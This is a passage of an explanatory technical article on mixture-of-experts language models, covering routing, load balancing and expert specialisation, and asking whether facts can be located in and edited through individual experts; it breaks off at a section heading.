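# Can facts be located and edited in the experts of a mixture-of-experts language model?

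## What a mixture-of-experts layer is, and why it suggests a map of knowledge

A mixture-of-experts language model has many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", in each layer and runs only a few of them on any given piece of text. The idea dates from the early 1990s. Engineers adopted it for language models because it lets a model store tens or hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) while using only as much computation on each word as a much smaller model would.

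Mixture-of-experts layers were not designed to make models easier to understand, but a small component in every layer, the router, picks the experts, and anyone who runs an open model can log its picks. Suppose the log shows that the router always picks one group of experts for text about Seattle and another for text about Paris. It would be natural to read the log as a map of where the model stores what it knows about each city, though that reading combines several claims that need separate evidence. If the reading were right, a person could use the map to find where to check a fact and which numbers to change to correct it.

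### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. After the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a model that has learned the fact puts most of the probability on "Seattle". This example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022).

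Almost all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector of numbers called a hidden state (4,096 numbers in Mixtral-8x7B) and pass these vectors through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. Without it, the hidden state at the word "of" could contain nothing about the Space Needle. The feed-forward block then processes each token's hidden state separately.

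Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that for layer $l$, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can examine what any single component added to it. For the same reason, a change to one component's output reaches the input of every later layer, which matters for editing.

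### The feed-forward block as a memory

In a conventional transformer the feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of the parameters. Such a block compares the incoming vector $x$ with a long list of stored vectors $k_i$. It passes each match through a simple function $f$, which in the plainest version turns negative numbers into zero. The result sets how much of a second stored vector, $v_i$, goes into the output:

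$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposes reading this formula as a lookup. Each $k_i$ is a key that responds to a pattern in the text, and each $v_i$ is the value that the block writes when that pattern appears. A neuron is the unit that links a key to its value.

They tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 such pairs in each layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the 25 training passages that triggered the key most strongly and asked graduate students what the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to passages that end in a time range, and another to passages about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, while keys in the upper layers more often responded to a subject.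 The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token a value favoured most matched the token that followed the key's strongest trigger passage in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but several thousand times the rate expected by chance.

Meng and colleagues applied the idea to facts. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) and hypothesise that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve it while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Their account is coarser than the earlier one because it treats the whole pattern of neuron activity as the key, which the block's second matrix turns into a value. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still attributes the movement of information mainly to attention and lists factual retrieval among the common functions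 of the feed-forward block.

However, a layer combines many of these memories at once. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's key-value pairs, and in at least 68% of cases the layer as a whole favoured a token that none of its individual values favoured. The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. A neuron is called monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a polysemantic neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

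The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, the concepts interfere with one another, but the network can tolerate this as long as few of them occur at the same time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks.

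A dense model, which has no experts, computes all of its key-value pairs for every token, so its architecture does not show which pairs are needed for a given fact.

### Experts and the router

A mixture-of-experts layer puts a pool of feed-forward networks where the single block used to be. These are the experts. They have the same structure and different contents, and attention stays as it was. For each expert the router holds one learned vector, the expert embedding, and the match between that vector and the token's hidden state is the expert's score. The router keeps the $k$ highest scores, a rule known as top-k routing. The experts it keeps are the routed set $S$ for that token in that layer, and the layer's output is

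$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ its routing weight, the share with which that output enters the sum. The computer never evaluates the experts outside $S$. Routing starts afresh for each token in each layer, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 480 routed sets in a model with 48 layers.

An expert is a feed-forward network, so the lookup reading applies to it unchanged. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on editing facts in such models, treats each expert as a separate key-value memory. On this view, the router determines which of a layer's memories act on a token.

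Three open models will come up often. Mixtral-8x7B, described by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), has a few large experts. OLMoE-1B-7B, described by Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues in *OLMoE* (2024), has many small ones, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has twice as many as OLMoE. None of the three has shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores, but some other models do. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two, according to *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025), and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has one, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026).

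| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Picked per token | Shared experts | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 15.7 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
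| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 35 billion | about 3 billion |

The last two columns show how the design saves computation. As Muennighoff and colleagues point out, OLMoE takes about as much compute to run as a dense model with one billion parameters, but the hardware must still hold all seven billion in memory.

The second motive for moving from a few large experts to many small ones was specialization, which bears directly on the idea of a map. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, argued that a layer with 8 or 16 experts forces each of them to absorb very different kinds of knowledge, and that several experts will learn the same common material because every token needs it. To help each expert acquire "non-overlapping and focused knowledge", they divided the experts into smaller ones and set some aside as shared experts for what all tokens have in common. Using smaller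 experts also allows far more combinations. Picking 2 experts out of 16 gives 120 possible routed sets, while picking 8 out of 64 gives 4,426,165,368. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the number is about 1.4 trillion for a single layer. If routing is an address system, it has room for very fine addresses, though training may not use it that way.

### The argument for a map

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, remark that the design "naturally fosters the intuition" that each expert is a unit of specialisation, and they call the nature of that specialisation controversial. Written out in full, the route from a log of the router's picks to a fact that someone can edit runs through five premises:

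1. Only the selected experts contribute to a layer's expert output (selection).
2. Selection follows what the input is about (specialisation).
3. The experts selected most are the ones that matter (causal importance).
4. Recall of a given fact depends on a few experts, and on the same ones however the question is put (localisation).
5. Changing those experts changes that fact and little else (editability).

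Premise 1 holds by design, because an expert outside the routed set has a weight of zero. Shared experts are the exception because they act on every token, so a fact stored in one of them would not show up in the router's log. The premise also covers only the expert output of one layer. The model's answer depends on attention and on everything already in the residual stream as well.

The other four premises are empirical, and the architecture guarantees none of them. Training does not give the router labels for a text's subject. It shapes the expert embeddings to improve next-token prediction, usually with an added penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. A hidden state carries information about subject matter, the token it belongs to, and that token's role in the sentence, and any of these could determine which experts it matches.

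Frequent selection also doesn't show that an expert influences the output. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and that the expert's output may still be close to zero. If the router picked one expert for nearly everything, that expert would top the usage count for questions about Seattle without contributing anything specific to them. Measuring an expert's influence requires an intervention such as ablation, which switches a component off to see what changes.

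Premise 4 goes from topics to single facts, which is a large step. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, or 6,144 in total, and it has surely learned far more facts than that, so they cannot each have their own expert. It remains open whether a single fact needs only a few experts, and whether those experts stay the same when the wording changes. "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and "Which city would you visit to go up the Space Needle?" consist of different tokens in a different order, so the routers receive different hidden states. If the model used different experts to produce the answer for each wording, the fact would have no single location.

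Premise 5 assumes the most. An expert that helps recall Seattle will also help recall other things, perhaps through the same neurons. The layer combines its output with those of the other selected experts in a weighted sum, which can dilute a change to one expert. The altered output also enters the residual stream that later routers read, so they may pick different experts, an effect called a routing shift.

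One premise can be false while another is true. A fact could depend on a handful of experts that no topic label fits, which would make premise 4 true even if premise 2 were false. If the most-used experts turn out not to matter much, usage counts are a poor way to find a fact, but a better method may still locate it.

### What would count as localised enough

How tightly a fact must be confined to particular experts depends on what somebody wants to do with the knowledge. For inspection, it can be enough to have a description of an expert, written from one set of texts, that predicts on new texts when the router will select the expert and how the expert's output will affect the model's predictions. Herbst and colleagues offer a working version of such a test. One language model reads passages on which an expert is highly active and writes a label for it, and a second model checks the label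 against passages the first has not seen. A good label should distinguish the passages that reach the expert from those that do not. "English prose" would fail because it fits most passages in both groups. A label can cover more than one fact, so "names of buildings and the cities they stand in" would pass if it predicted well.

The standard for editing is premise 5, which researchers measure with three scores. Suppose an edit is meant to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation is how often it does so for paraphrases of that prompt, and specificity measures whether unrelated facts have stayed the same. In one test, Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records, each with a factual statement, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact, one for each score. The scores mean little in isolation,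 because a model that answers "Paris" to every question has perfect efficacy and generalisation, and an unedited model has perfect specificity.

An expert can meet one standard and fail the other. Barez and colleagues caution that identifying a mechanism and confirming it by intervention does not automatically give researchers reliable control over the behaviour it produces. An expert that handled only the geography of the United States would be easy to describe but risky to edit, because thousands of other facts would share its weights. An edit could also score well on all three counts in an expert that nobody can describe, because an editing method needs weights it can change safely but does not need a description of what those weights did before.

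## How expert embeddings decide which parameters are used

Of the five premises, only selection holds by design, and it depends on very few parameters. Mixtral-8x7B has eight expert embeddings of 4,096 numbers in each of its 32 layers, or about one million of its 47 billion parameters. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) notes that this negligible share still fully determines which of Mixtral's experts contribute to a token. Interpreting a log of the router's selections as a map of where knowledge is stored therefore requires knowing what the embeddings respond to.

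### The routing calculation

Let $u$ be a token's hidden state as it enters the router, after attention has added its output and a normalisation step has rescaled the result. Let $e_n$ be the embedding of expert $n$. The router multiplies each number in $u$ by the number in the same position in $e_n$ and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is the expert's score:

$$s_n = u \cdot e_n.$$

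Once top-k routing has picked the routed set $S$, the router turns the scores of those experts into routing weights with a softmax, a function whose outputs are positive and add up to one:

$$g_n = \frac{\exp(s_n)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(s_j)} \quad \text{for } n \in S.$$

The layer then multiplies the experts' outputs by these weights and adds the results. Gu and colleagues use this form in their work on editing. The router of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, also adds a learned constant to each expert's score, according to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026).

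Suppose that a layer has four experts and keeps two of them, and that a hidden state has only two numbers.

| Expert | Embedding | Score for u = (2, 1) | Score for u = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.7) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |

For $u = (2, 1)$, the router keeps experts 3 and 1, and experts 2 and 4 do not run. The scores of experts 3 and 1 are close, so the softmax gives them similar weights, 0.525 and 0.475. For $u = (1, 2)$, expert 2 replaces expert 1. Expert 3 stays because its embedding points between those of experts 1 and 2.

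This calculation doesn't use an expert's contents, which are linked to its embedding only by training. If an engineer swapped the feed-forward networks of experts 1 and 4 but left the embeddings in place, the router would make the same picks in this layer.

Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes routing this way. A softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the same experts are selected, but their weights differ. In the example, the weights become 0.444 and 0.401, and the remaining 0.155 goes to experts that don't run. Unless the model rescales the two weights to add up to one, the layer's output shrinks when the router spreads its scores over many experts. Routing weights are therefore not always comparable between models.

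### Length and direction

A dot product depends on how well two vectors align and on their lengths. Stretching the embedding of expert 2 from (0, 1) to (0, 2.2) keeps its direction but raises its score for $u = (2, 1)$ from 1 to 2.2. Expert 2 then displaces expert 1, although $u$ lies 27 degrees from the embedding of expert 1 and 63 degrees from that of expert 2. In *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022) identified this effect, in which some experts receive more tokens because their embeddings are longer. If a hidden state points away from an embedding, a longer embedding makes the score more negative instead. An expert may therefore rank high in a usage count partly because its embedding is long, and only partly because the embedding matches the subject of the text.

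Cosine routing removes the effect by dividing the score by both lengths:

$$s_n = \frac{u \cdot e_n}{\|u\|\,\|e_n\|}.$$

For $u = (2, 1)$, the cosine scores of experts 3, 1 and 2 are 0.95, 0.89 and 0.45, and lengthening expert 2's embedding doesn't change them. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, and a softmax over such a narrow range gives nearly equal weights. Chi and colleagues therefore divide the scores by a learned number, the temperature, which can make the weights differ more. They also project the hidden state into a much smaller space before comparing it with the embeddings, using 16 dimensions for 32 experts.

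They used cosine scoring to improve training. They showed mathematically that the correction a hidden state receives through the router during training is a weighted sum of expert embeddings, so training pulls hidden states towards those embeddings and makes the hidden states less varied. On seven multilingual benchmarks, their cosine model averaged 65.3, against 63.8 for a comparable dot-product model and 61.4 for a dense one. The test model was an encoder that filled in masked words and had a single expert layer, so it was quite different from current language models. Dot-product scoring is still the usual choice, though some models built for interpretability use cosines, such as the one in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025).

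Inspecting the embeddings on their own can also mislead. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the counterexample of adding the same vector to every expert embedding in a layer. Adding (10, 10) in the example makes the four embeddings point in nearly the same direction, but it also raises every score for $u = (2, 1)$ by 30. The selection and weights stay the same because dot-product routing depends only on the differences between embeddings.

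### Regions and boundaries

Expert 1 outscores expert 2 wherever $u \cdot (e_1 - e_2)$ is positive. In the example, this happens when the first number in $u$ is larger than the second, so the boundary between the two experts is the diagonal line where the numbers are equal. Each pair of experts has a flat boundary like this, and together the boundaries divide the space of hidden states into regions, each with its own routed set. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* that the top-k step alone determines the regions, while the softmax affects only the size of each expert's contribution.

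A layer can have at most as many regions as there are ways to choose $k$ experts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which chooses 8 of 128 experts, that maximum is the 1.4 trillion mentioned earlier. A layer may have far fewer. In the toy layer, only four of the six possible pairs can occur. Experts 1 and 2, for instance, never form the top pair, because any hidden state that scores high for both also scores high for expert 3.

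When the router keeps a single expert, each expert is used in one compact region of this space. With larger $k$, the hidden states that use an expert form a union of regions, which can have an awkward shape. For example, if three experts' embeddings point in evenly spaced directions around a circle and the router keeps two, each expert runs everywhere except in the wedge where its score is lowest. Two hidden states can then both use an expert while the state halfway between them does not. The geometry alone therefore does not guarantee one cluster of similar inputs per expert, and Lasy and colleagues hypothesise that real experts do cover collections of unrelated narrow subjects.

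The router also uses only a small part of the hidden state. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) shows that with $E$ experts, at most $E - 1$ directions of the hidden state can affect how the experts are ranked. For Mixtral, that is at most 7 of 4,096 directions. In a version of OLMoE, where the limit is 63, a simple decoder recovered 99.8% of the selected experts from the hidden state's components along the 63 directions the router uses, but only 66.9% from its components along the 63 directions in which hidden states vary most. A subject could therefore be prominent in the hidden state and still have little effect on which experts run.

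Within the directions that affect the router's scores, similar hidden states get similar scores. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) compared pairs of tokens from web text in five models. Pairs with close hidden states always had close router scores, while pairs with distant hidden states had scores that were sometimes close and sometimes far apart. Wang and colleagues call similarity of hidden states "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert usage, but these results support only "sufficient", since dissimilar states sometimes get the same experts too. Two texts reaching the same expert is therefore not enough to conclude that the model represents them similarly.

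Similar scores can still produce different routed sets, because the selection changes abruptly at a boundary. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the lowest score the router keeps and the highest it rejects. Labzin and colleagues prove that the routed set stays the same if every score changes by less than $\gamma/2$. For $u = (2, 1)$, the gap is 1, so changes below 0.5 do not affect the routed set. For $u = (1.1, 1)$, the gap is 0.1, so lowering the first score and raising the second by just over 0.05 each replaces expert 1 with expert 2. How often this happens depends on how many hidden states lie near a boundary. In a simulation in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), the same small change to a router flipped more assignments when more inputs lay close to the boundary.

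A flip may do little damage. If a layer selects eight experts and their weights add up to one, the lowest weight is at most one eighth. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, replaced the eighth-ranked expert in OLMoE with the ninth, the tenth or even the last, and found that this barely changed the pattern of influence on later routers. They suggest that the selected experts are partly redundant. They did not check the model's answers, so a particular fact might still depend on the expert that drops out.

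### Why a sentence has no single address

The name "Space Needle" takes up at least two tokens in most vocabularies, and each token has its own routed set of experts in every layer. So do the tokens around the name, whose hidden states may carry information about the building because attention has moved it there. Which experts a sentence uses therefore depends on which tokens and layers are counted and how their routed sets are combined.

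Conclusions about routing can depend on which layer is examined. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in computer code. The two uses shared many experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers, as the hidden state absorbed more of the context. By contrast, in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) used parallel texts in several languages and found that routing depended on the language in the early and late layers but was much more similar across languages in the middle layers. A researcher looking for a fact that the model can state in both English and French would therefore see less similar routing between the two languages in layer 2 than in the middle layers.

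One could instead treat the whole sequence of experts a token passes through across the layers as its address. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured the diversity of these paths in a network with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, using about 7 million tokens. With ordinary, separate routers, the entropy of the paths was 22.2 bits, close to the roughly 22.7 bits it would have been if every token had taken a different path. An exact path therefore seldom recurs, and a usable address would have to group similar paths together.

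### How earlier layers influence later routers

The router in layer 20 reads only the residual stream, so anything that earlier layers wrote there can affect its picks. Li and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, used this to trace where an expert's score comes from. Because the stream is a sum and the score is a dot product, the score splits into a sum as well:

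$$s_n = e_n \cdot \tilde{t} + \sum_c e_n \cdot \tilde{a}_c + \sum_c e_n \cdot \tilde{m}_c.$$

Here $t$ is the token's initial embedding, $a_c$ is the attention output of layer $c$, and $m_c$ is the output of that layer's experts. The tilde means that each part has been rescaled in the same way as the whole hidden state. A positive term promotes expert $n$ and a negative one inhibits it. A component that adds the same amount to every expert's score doesn't change the ranking, so Li and colleagues measure a component's influence by how much its contributions vary from expert to expert.

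They applied the method to the first 32 tokens of web passages in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. The token itself strongly influences routing in the first two expert layers, but this influence fades quickly. It also reflects grammar. When they plotted the scores that different tokens produce, function words such as conjunctions and determiners formed separate clusters, while nouns, verbs and adjectives were mixed together. Attention influences routing most in the bottom layers, and in some models again near the top. Elsewhere, the outputs of earlier experts usually influence routing most.

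A few experts have an outsized effect on routing in later layers. In OLMoE, counting layers and experts from zero, the contribution of expert 9 in layer 1 is largest around layer 6 and peaks again near layer 10. To check that this influence was causal, Li and colleagues removed the contributions of each layer 1 expert in turn and recorded how far the top eight experts moved in the rankings of layers 5, 10 and 15. Removing expert 9 moved them far more than removing any other expert, and most of the other removals hardly moved them. Across the experts of layer 1, the correlation between the variance measure and the size of these movements was between 0.58 and 0.71, so the measure is a decent guide to causal influence but not a substitute for an intervention.

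In a further ablation, they set the output of expert 9 in layer 1 to zero. This removed layer 1's influence on later routing and most of layer 4's, which came from expert 14. They conclude that expert 9 first activates expert 14, and that the two then shape later routing together. The same experts stood out on mathematical text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 92 in layer 2 kept the greatest influence of any expert through all the following layers.

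These findings complicate any test of where a fact is stored. Suppose that ablating expert 9 in layer 1 stopped OLMoE from correctly naming the Space Needle's city. The expert might have stored the fact, or removing it might have caused later layers to route the token to the wrong experts. Editing the expert is also risky, because changing its output can change routing many layers later.

The dependence between layers is also regular enough to predict. Labzin and colleagues took the part of the hidden state that each router reads, rotated these parts into a common coordinate system, and fitted a single linear rule to predict each layer's state from the previous layer's. In four models, the rule explained between 39% and 71% of the variation in the next layer's state. Fitting a separate rule for every pair of layers did only somewhat better. A log from a 48-layer model therefore provides less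 evidence than 48 independent observations would. If experts in layers 10 and 11 both respond to a subject, the second response may largely follow from the first.

### Load balancing

Without a penalty that spreads tokens evenly, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts receive more updates, improve faster and attract still more tokens, while the rest are rarely used. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that uneven use also affects speed, because large models keep their experts on different processors and one overloaded expert slows down the whole system. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), models trained without any penalty for uneven use were much worse than models trained with one.

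The usual penalty is

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it, from a softmax over all the experts. Training cannot adjust the count $f_i$ directly, but it can lower $P_i$ for experts with a high $f_i$, which makes the router less likely to pick them next time.

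The penalty depends heavily on which tokens are counted. Suppose a layer has four experts and picks one per token, and training uses one sequence of code and one equally long sequence of legal text. The router splits the code evenly between experts 1 and 2 and the legal text evenly between experts 3 and 4, choosing each expert with probability close to 1. Over both sequences, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, and the penalty is 1, the value for perfectly even use. Within either sequence alone, two experts get half the tokens each and two get none, so the penalty is 2. A penalty calculated over both sequences therefore allows this split, while one calculated for each sequence pushes the router to send some code to every expert.

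According to Qiu and colleagues, common training software splits each training batch into micro-batches that contain only a few sequences, often from a single domain, and calculates the penalty within each one. They proposed adding up the counts across the whole training batch instead, and compared the two methods in models of three sizes. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

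| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences counted together | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 48.97 → 49.84 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 59.99 → 60.78 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 54.98 → 57.30 |

The balancing method also affected routing. With micro-batch balancing, the experts' selection frequencies were similar for English literature, code and mathematics, and none exceeded 0.15. With global-batch balancing, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most frequently selected experts, and these hardly overlapped with the ones selected most for code. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they looked mainly at selection frequencies and did not validate the specialisation more rigorously, so the result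 shows which experts run but not what they contribute.

A global batch is larger and more varied than a micro-batch, and either difference could explain the improvement. One test separated the two by calculating the balance from a random sample of the global batch with only as many tokens as a micro-batch. In the smallest model, trained on 120 billion tokens, perplexity was 8.041 with the random sample, 8.038 with the full global batch and 8.167 with ordinary micro-batches. Variety therefore accounts for almost all of the gain. Balancing over the global batch made each training step of the largest model take 5.8% longer, but adding back a very weak micro-batch penalty cut the slowdown to 2.6%.

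Wang and colleagues offer a possible explanation of how a narrow batch spreads a topic across many experts. They split each hidden state into a direction that all tokens in the batch share and a remainder that distinguishes them. The shared direction pushes every token towards the same experts, so in a simplified model the load-balancing penalty is lowest when that direction adds the same amount to every expert's score and thus stops affecting selection. In a batch made up entirely of code, the tokens share the fact that they are code, and the penalty trains the router not to use it. They found that the router suppressed the shared direction in gpt-oss-20b but not in Trinity-Mini, which was trained without the penalty. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing.

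Models like Trinity-Mini balance their experts in other ways. One method adds a bias to each expert's score when the router ranks the experts, and raises the bias if the expert gets too few tokens. The bias doesn't affect the routing weights. In the toy layer, a bias of 1.5 would raise expert 2's ranking score for $u = (2, 1)$ from 1 to 2.5 and put it in the routed set, but its original score would give it a weight of only 0.25. The log would list expert 2 as selected, even though it was selected to balance the load. This method also depends on batch variety. In the smallest model, Qiu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.521 when the bias was set from micro-batches and 8.080 when it was set from the global batch.

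The choice of balancing method is hard to reverse later. When Qiu and colleagues switched a model from micro-batch to global-batch balancing after a tenth of its training, it ended with a perplexity of 7.283, compared with 7.383 without the switch and 7.199 with global-batch balancing from the start. They attribute the shortfall to routing choices that settle early in training. Alibaba used global-batch balancing for the Qwen3 models, so the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B could specialize by topic more than those in a model balanced on micro-batches. Two models with the same architecture can therefore show very different patterns of expert use on the same texts because they were balanced differently, and the finished weights don't record which method was used.

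## What experts specialise in

The second premise, that the model selects experts by what the input is about, is hard to test because researchers use "specialisation" for at least four patterns. Suppose an expert runs on the token "Needle" in a sentence about Seattle. If it specialises by topic, it also runs on other text about cities or architecture, whatever the words are. If it specialises by token or syntax, it runs either because of the word itself, in which case it might also run on "Needle" in a sewing manual, or because the token ends a name. If it specialises in a fine-grained task, it performs one narrow operation, such as making a city's name more likely after "located in". Or it may handle a bundle of unrelated features, such as landmarks, chemical suffixes and closing brackets, so no single description fits it.

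Someone could read a log of the router's choices as a subject index only if experts specialised by topic. If they specialised by token or by task, the log would still be predictable, but it would list words or operations. If each expert handled a bundle of things, the label "the landmark expert" would be true but badly incomplete, and someone who edited that expert wouldn't know from the label that it also handled suffixes and brackets.

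### What the first counts found

In 2024, the developers of several open models looked for specialisation by counting which tokens were sent to each expert. Jiang and colleagues calculated what share of each Mixtral expert's tokens came from each part of the Pile, a large text collection divided by source into parts such as ArXiv papers, GitHub code and PubMed articles. They saw no obvious pattern by topic and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues found that routing depended mainly on the token's identity and little on its context. Muennighoff and colleagues found that certain experts in OLMoE received an outsized share of text from specialised sources, and that certain experts favoured particular vocabulary.

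Later researchers disagree on how to classify these results. Herbst and colleagues cite the DeepSeekMoE paper as evidence that experts specialise by topic, while Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Specialization through Collaboration*, list it among the studies that found token identity more important.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. They calculated an expert's preference for each part by dividing the part's share of the expert's tokens by its share of the whole corpus. If GitHub supplies 10% of the corpus and 30% of the tokens that reach an expert, the expert's preference for GitHub is 3. In a layer of dedicated topic experts, most preferences would be near 0 and a few would be very high. In an early, a middle and a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, most were close to 1, although some individual experts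 strongly preferred GitHub or ArXiv.

These counts can miss specialisation. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAE Interprets MoE* that the source label covers a whole document, while the router decides token by token. A mathematics problem may consist largely of a story about trains or apples, and a count by source treats every word as mathematics. The sources are also broad categories for a layer with 128 experts, and a plain count treats an expert with a tiny routing weight the same as the one that dominates the layer's output. A flat count is therefore good evidence that no expert specialises in all of GitHub, but weak evidence that none specialises in Java. It may also reflect how the developers balanced the load during training.

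### Neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues (ICML 2026) first studied the neurons inside each expert, using k-sparse probing to measure how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect a concept. The method finds the $k$ neurons whose average activity differs most between tokens that have the concept and tokens that don't, then trains the classifier on those neurons alone. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is close to monosemantic for the concept, whereas needing 64 means the concept is spread across many neurons.

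They probed six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 elements of program code and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (how many of the classifier's "yes" answers are right) and recall (how many of the true cases it finds) into a number between 0 and 1. Classifiers that used a single neuron often came close to their best possible score in the experts but did poorly in dense models. The gap shrank as $k$ grew.

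Models with sparser routing had cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth, but higher than the dense models. Size alone does not seem to explain why the mixture-of-experts models scored higher than the dense ones, because OLMoE scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same developers with roughly as many total parameters.

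However, the comparison favours experts in two ways. The score reported for each concept is the best in the whole model, which means the best of 1,024 experts in OLMoE but of only 32 feed-forward blocks in OLMo-7B. Each expert's probes also used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. If nine tenths of those tokens have the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept scores 0.95. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they do not measure how much of the experts' advantage comes from this filtering rather than from the neurons.

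Small artificial networks give some independent support. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports on 100 toy models with ten experts each, trained from a standard random initialisation. Of the 1,000 experts, 539 represented at least one feature monosemantically, and 152 of those represented two or more. Experts with one such feature ran on 67% of inputs where that feature appeared alone, but on only 18% of inputs where it appeared with others. Their average use was just under 10%. So even when an expert represents a feature cleanly, the router may not choose it every time the feature is present, and in ordinary text many features are present at once.

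### Labels for whole experts

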